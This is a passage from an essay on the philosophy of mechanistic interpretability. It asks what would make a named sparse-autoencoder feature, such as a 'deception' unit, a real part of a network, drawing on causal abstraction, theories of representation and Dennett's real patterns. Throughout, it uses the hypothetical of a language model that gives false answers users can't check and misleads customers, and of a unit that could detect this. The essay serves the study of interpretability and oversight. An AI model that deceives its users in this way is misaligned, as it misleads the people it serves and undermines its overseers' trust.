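Messick and Kane's view avoids the question of whether a construct exists, but Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in saying what a test measures. A nomological network specifies what a reasoning test measures by relating reasoning to particular tasks and to other abilities, such as working memory. It doesn't require reasoning to exist as a separate thing inside the model.

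Borsboom and colleagues doubt that such relations can determine the meaning of more than a few psychological terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may be thin because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a language model can be given any number. Researchers can likewise check an SAE unit on thousands of passages in an afternoon. But the passages help decide between two explanations only if they include cases, like the sarcastic manager, where the explanations lead to different predictions.

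A realist might answer that interpretability research can find the attribute inside the model. Freiesleben considers the results too fragmentary so far, because they mostly concern narrow things such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Robust links between internal structures and the behaviour associated with complex abilities would convince him. Kästner and Crook, whom he cites on this point, are more hopeful. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that researchers should use strategies from the life sciences to uncover how a whole system is organised.

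Freiesleben is right about the current evidence for abstract names, but he objects to the results, not the method, so better results could answer him. His procedure for validating a benchmark relies on correlations between scores. Applied to an SAE unit, it would leave out the most useful evidence, which comes from experiments. Researchers can add experimental laws to the nomological network, such as "ablating this unit makes the model deceive less", and these directly test the causal half of Borsboom's definition.

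Access helps less with the other half, whether the attribute exists. Suppose researchers trace a unit completely and find that it fires when the model is about to give a false answer that the user can't check. They could still disagree about whether this is deception, because the weights don't contain a definition of deception. Nanda and colleagues didn't have this problem with modular addition, which mathematics defines. The definition of "deception" has to come from the network of laws, so researchers need those laws even if they agree with Borsboom.

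Researchers also have to say why an experiment supports their causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Many treated a good test score as causal support by itself. For example, a researcher who ablates the deception unit, sees less deception, and concludes that the unit causes deception is assuming that the edit didn't simply make the model worse at writing coherently. Checking whether the model still writes good fiction and sarcasm would test that assumption.

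## What would make a named feature real?

A network may not use a unit named "deception" at all, or it may use the unit for something other than deception. Philosophers separate these problems by distinguishing a vehicle, the internal state that carries a meaning, from its content, the meaning it carries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both the vehicle and the content. For example, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" can refer to a direction in a model's activation space or to what a text is about.

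Evidence about how a unit affects a model's behavior may reveal little about what the unit represents, and vice versa. For example, if ablating a unit stops a model from misleading its users, the unit contributes to that behavior, but it might represent "the user can't check this" rather than deception.

### What different fields call a representation

Researchers often express the claim that a unit is real by saying that it "represents" deception, and this word means different things in different fields. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort its meanings into three levels:

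- **Information.** An internal state represents anything it carries information about. In this sense, which is common in machine learning, your heart rate represents how excited you are.
- **Usability.** The information must also matter to the system's goals or be in a format that the system could read. Signals from the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Neuroscientists often test the format by checking whether a linear classifier can read the information.
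- **Use.** The state must actually affect what the system does. Some philosophers reserve the word "representation" for such states.

If a linear probe detects deception in a model's activations, many computer scientists and neuroscientists would say that the model represents deception. A philosopher who also requires the model to use that information would accept the same measurements but say that nobody has yet shown that the model represents deception.

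Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research. For example, someone comparing how well two layers preserve their input doesn't need to show that later layers use it. But the first level is too permissive to support a name. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and the texture of surfaces, so at the first level it represents all three.

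### Information, use and error

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed stricter criteria, which Yetman quotes and partly disputes in *Representation in large language models* (2025). Under these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A unit named "plural subject", in a model that must choose between "is" and "are", can illustrate all three.

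The information criterion asks whether knowing the unit's state reduces uncertainty about the subject. The usual measure is mutual information:

$$I(R, Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ in bits, and $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after observing the unit's state $R$. If half of all subjects are plural, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the unit fires on 90% of plural subjects and 10% of singular ones, 0.47 bits remain, so the unit carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the subject is plural.

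The unit meets the use criterion if the model uses this information to choose the verb. Switching the unit on after "The key" should then make the model write "are". Harding also warns that some tests of use don't single out one property. According to Williams and colleagues, she argues this about Iterative Null Space Projection, which removes all the information a linear classifier could use to identify a property, but may also remove information about a different property that usually accompanies it.

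A name that can never be wrong about an input only restates which inputs activate the unit. A unit that represents "plural subject" would misrepresent its input if it fired after "The key to the cabinets" and the model wrote "are". The subject is singular, so the firing would be an error, and that error would explain the wrong verb. If error were impossible, one could just as well say that the unit represents "a plural noun nearby" and fired correctly because of "cabinets".

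Yetman leaves misrepresentation off the list. Harding wants correct representations to explain success and incorrect ones to explain failure, but accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while one who uses only the highways will do fine with a map that has the highways right and every other street wrong. Yetman also notes that knowledge is a representational state, even though nobody can know something false.

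These examples show that accuracy doesn't guarantee success and isn't always fully required for it. They are weaker evidence that a theory of representation can leave out misrepresentation. The highway map is wrong about the other streets only because maps can misrepresent streets. Yetman could reply that a theory needs no separate criterion for misrepresentation if its other conditions already determine what the map is about.

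Those conditions require that the system can use the information, that using it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the state plays a causal role in this behaviour. A map used only to soak up spilt milk doesn't meet them. They also rule out much of the information a map carries, such as information about the ink at the factory that printed it, because nothing a driver does with the map depends on the ink. They don't clearly determine whether a feature should be named "plural subject" or "a plural noun nearby", since the verb the model produces depends on both.

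Harding and Yetman also disagree about scope. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so a unit could represent plural subjects in one kind of sentence and not in another. Yetman thinks this makes the claim less useful as an explanation. Having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

### A variable in a simpler model

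Harding's criteria apply to one internal state at a time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from a whole computation instead. On this account, a network carries out a computation if the computation is a simpler causal model of what the network does. A feature is then real if it plays the part of a variable in that model.

Their example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The task is to decide whether the relation within one pair of objects, same or different, is also the relation within a second pair. For two diamonds and two smiling faces, the answer is yes. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because the objects within each pair differ. For two diamonds and a smile with a frown, the answer is no.

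A simple causal model of the task has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and $B_2$ does the same for the second pair. The answer $C$ is 1, meaning "yes", if $B_1 = B_2$. The following network, a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues describe, solves the task for objects coded as 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

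$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)$$

An output of 0 means "yes". In the translation from the network's state to the simple model, $B_1$ is 1 if $h_1 = h_2$, and $B_2$ is 1 if $h_3 = h_4$. The translation must also hold under intervention. The table shows the results of copying activations from other runs into a run on the input (1, 1, 1, 0), in which only the first pair matches.

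| Edit to the network | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | Network's answer | Same edit in the simple model | Simple model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | No | None | No |
| Copy $h_1, h_2$ from a run where the first pair differs | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes | Set $B_1$ to 0 | Yes |
| Copy $h_3, h_4$ from a run where the second pair matches | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes | Set $B_2$ to 1 | Yes |
| Make both edits | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | No | Set $B_1$ to 0 and $B_2$ to 1 | No |

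In general, let $L$ be the network, $H$ the simple model and $i$ an edit to the network. One function, $\omega$, translates edits, and another, $\tau$, translates the resulting states. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every edit that $\omega$ covers. Editing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and running the simple model. The edits covered here use only values that some input produces. Setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 1, which no input does, would translate as "the first pair matches", but the network would then answer "no" even when the second pair matches too.

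In this network, no single neuron stands for "the first pair matches". Someone who labelled neuron $h_1$ from its inputs would correctly say that it fires only if the first object is 1 and the second is 0, but $h_1$ and $h_2$ represent the variable together. In trained networks, the variable can be harder to find. Geiger and others looked for it in a network that had learned this task, and found no group of neurons that acted as $B_1$ or $B_2$. After they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, they found directions that did.

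This account is close to Borsboom's realism, since a named variable has to exist in the network and affect its output. It also predicts what combinations of edits will do, which a list of separate ablations may not. The main objection is that the result depends on which translations one allows. For example, a circuit might first compute whether the first pair matches, $D_1$, and then compute the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four objects. No part of this circuit records whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when $D_1 = D_2$, so a translation can treat "$D_1$ equals $D_2$" as the missing variable $B_2$. Under this translation, setting $B_1$ to 0 requires fixing $D_1$ at 0 and replacing the rule for $D_2$ with one that gives 1 whenever the second pair differs.

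Few people would say that this circuit checks the second pair. Sutter and colleagues even show that, with no limit on translations, almost any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept such cases as implementations, because the translation lets someone control the system in the simple model's terms. But they think a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, a child who really checks whether the second pair matches should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down.

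As evidence that this works for language models, Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables using only linear translations. These variables helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira. The result supports a preference for simple translations, but nobody has shown that linear ones are always the right choice. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store them in a way that no linear translation captures.

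### Patterns that shorten a description

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more relaxed standard: a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe or predict the data more efficiently than by listing every detail, even with some errors. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Predicting where it will be after 400 steps takes one addition per coordinate, while applying the rules to every cell of a 1,000-by-1,000 grid takes 400 million updates. The short method fails if the glider hits something, but Dennett still counts gliders as real.

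We can calculate the same kind of saving for a label. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. Someone who knows only this total needs about 8,100 bits to record which tokens they are. Suppose also that a label fits 1,200 tokens, and the unit fires on 900 of them. Given the label, it takes about 970 bits to record which 300 of the 1,200 tokens the unit doesn't fire on, and about 1,140 to record the 100 activations that the label misses. Even if writing down the label takes another 400 bits, using it saves more than 5,000.

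A label can therefore pick out something real even if a quarter of the tokens it fits don't activate the unit. Two labels for one unit can also both be real, for instance if one is short and the other is longer but makes fewer errors. However, the calculation leaves out how much someone must already know to understand the words in the label, which is little for "tokens that begin with 'coff'" and a lot for "deception".

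A standard based on prediction can also be too easy to meet. The unit that fired on "trainers" in Heap and colleagues' untrained network passes, because the label shortens the record of when the unit fires. The pattern is real, but training didn't create it, and the network has no task to use it for. A defender of Dennett can answer that the standard has to be applied to the right data. If the claim is about the network's computation, the label must also help predict the network's later activations and outputs.

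Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, equate structure with compressibility, but point out that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file doesn't help anyone understand the original. They add a more demanding standard, that an explanation should match the network's activations at every stage, not just its outputs. They compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers posit and then have to discover, which makes features hypothetical constructs.

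Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct set of parts. A biologist can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single step or explain it by channels in the cell's membrane, and neither description is the only real one. They suggest that feature splitting may be equally harmless, so that "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be real. Researchers should prefer whichever better helps answer their question, but they still need causal evidence for either.

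### Labels as tools for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, judge SAEs by what people can do with them. They distinguish acting on a concept someone has already chosen from discovering one nobody had thought of. SAEs have done badly at acting on chosen concepts. Across 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, probes on SAE activations did no better than probes on the model's own activations. In a separate test with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected them better than SAE units. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

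An SAE can list concepts that nobody has specified, unlike a probe or a prompt. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on numerical summaries of news headlines and looked for units that predicted how many readers a headline attracted. The labels included "protests or actions of dissent" and "'how to' or 'what to do' questions". Anyone can then test the hypothesis by sorting new headlines by hand and comparing their readership. If it holds up, it doesn't matter whether the SAE found a real part of the network or whether another SAE would contain the same unit. The label is close to an intervening variable, useful as a summary of observations.

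This argument works well for discoveries about headlines. Peng and colleagues' other main example is research into which concepts a language model represents when it adds numbers or writes a poem. Those discoveries are about the network itself, and nobody can confirm them by sorting texts. A label such as "plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" can suggest a useful experiment, but that doesn't show that the model plans, because even a wrong label may lead researchers to try the right experiment.

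### Who decides what counts as truthfulness?

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* (2026), a post on an online forum, argues that the difficulty starts before any experiment, when researchers choose how to define their variables. Causal methods assume that these definitions are already clear, and can't supply or check them. In an example the post takes from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, nobody can say whether obesity causes death without first specifying how one would change a person's obesity, since surgery, diet and illness could have different effects. Similarly, before claiming that an attention head makes a model truthful, someone has to decide what counts as truthful and which change to the head to consider.

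"Helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't expose the provider to legal liability" are different variables, and no theorem shows which one to use. The post recommends describing each variable in plain language, having a language model judge which texts fit the description, and checking its judgements by hand. Researchers should then publish the labelling procedure, which the post describes as more valuable than the code. Someone who disagrees with a definition can inspect a hundred labelled texts and propose a better one.

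In the discussion, a reader asks whether methods that find patterns without labels, as SAEs do, might be objective. The reply is that these methods replace the choice of labels with choices of data and of assumptions such as independence. This applies to SAEs, since someone has to choose the sparsity penalty, size and training text.

"Irreducibly subjective" is too strong if it suggests that every choice is equally good. Once researchers have defined a variable, the network's behaviour determines whether an edit has the predicted effect, and some definitions will predict much better than others. The post is more convincing about words such as "truthful" and "deceptive" than about mathematically defined terms, and publishing the labelling procedure would help even those who reject the post's philosophy. But agreement among judges shows only that they apply a word to texts in the same way,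 not that any unit has that content.

### Flies or small dark moving things

Even complete agreement about a unit's causal role may not settle what it represents. Philosophers often illustrate this with a frog. Cells in the frog's eye respond to small dark moving things, and their signal makes the frog snap at them. In the wild, most of those things are flies. The frog clearly uses the signal, but the signal could mean either "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

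Throwing pellets at the frog doesn't show whether the signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing", because both answers predict that the frog will snap at them. Under the first answer, the frog has misidentified the pellet. Under the second, it has identified the pellet correctly, even though the pellet is poor food.

One proposed solution is to ask what the signal is for. Frogs have the signal because it helped their ancestors eat, and pellets aren't food, so snapping at one looks like an error. Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the part of the human brain that responds to faces. If it responded the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces, one could say that it represents "faces or face-like things" and is never wrong. But if we assume its job is to recognise people, we can call its response to an outlet a misrepresentation. Knowing the job may still not settle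 exactly what a signal represents. The frog's ancestors ate by catching flies, but flies and small dark moving things were mostly the same in their ponds, so the signal's job could be described as detecting either.

A "deception" unit has the same ambiguity. If it fires on lies and also on lines that actors speak, it may represent deception and misfire on the actors' lines, or represent "saying what one doesn't believe" and correctly fire on both. Testing more passages can show exactly which inputs activate the unit, but not which activations are errors. Appealing to a purpose helps less here than it does for the frog, because basic training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, and registering that a character's line is untrue may help the model continue a play whether or not anyone is deceived.

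Geiger and colleagues run into this problem with hierarchical equality. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives the wrong answer. We can say that the network follows the simple model and has misrepresented that pair, or we can add the exception to the model, which then fits perfectly and leaves no error. Calling it misrepresentation requires preferring the simple model even though it fits less well. One possible reason they mention for preferring it is that the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. Researchers could check whether further training stops the "deception" unit from firing on actors. If it did, that would favour the label "deception", though the result could depend on what the training rewarded.

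Researchers also have to distinguish deception from lying, which Williams and colleagues describe as asserting something one doesn't believe. A footballer's feint deceives without asserting anything. Tests that contain only false statements therefore can't distinguish a unit for deception from a unit for lying. For the name to apply to the model's own behaviour, the model must also have intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether any current model does.

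### One unit with a mixed record

Consider a "deception" unit that fires on most lies and also on actors' lines. Ablating it makes the model mislead customers less about products, but makes no difference when the model bluffs at cards. In a retrained SAE, two units share its work. The positions would probably judge it like this:

| | Is the unit a real part of the network? | Is "deception" the right name? |
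|---|---|---|
| Harding | Yes, for the task of answering questions about products | It can be, if firing on actors' lines is an error |
| Yetman | Yes, if it enables robust behaviour | Doubtful, since it has no role in bluffing |
| Geiger and colleagues | Perhaps only as part of a variable that several units carry together | Yes, if a model with a "deception" variable predicts edits and new cases |
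| Dennett | Yes, if describing its activity helps to predict what the network does | Yes, and "saying what one doesn't believe" may be just as real |
| Peng and colleagues | This matters little if the discovery is about texts | Yes, if it leads to a hypothesis that others can confirm |
| *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* | This depends on which variables and edits the researchers chose | Nobody can say until someone publishes what counts as deception |

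Some of these differences would shrink with more experiments. If the unit mattered in nine of ten further tasks, Harding and Yetman would describe it nearly the same way. If the two units in the retrained SAE always had to change together to affect the output, Geiger and colleagues would have good reason to treat them as one variable.

The actors' lines are different, because everyone already agrees that the unit fires on them. An engineer using the unit to catch a model misleading its users will count these activations as false alarms, while a researcher studying how the model follows a play may count them as correct.
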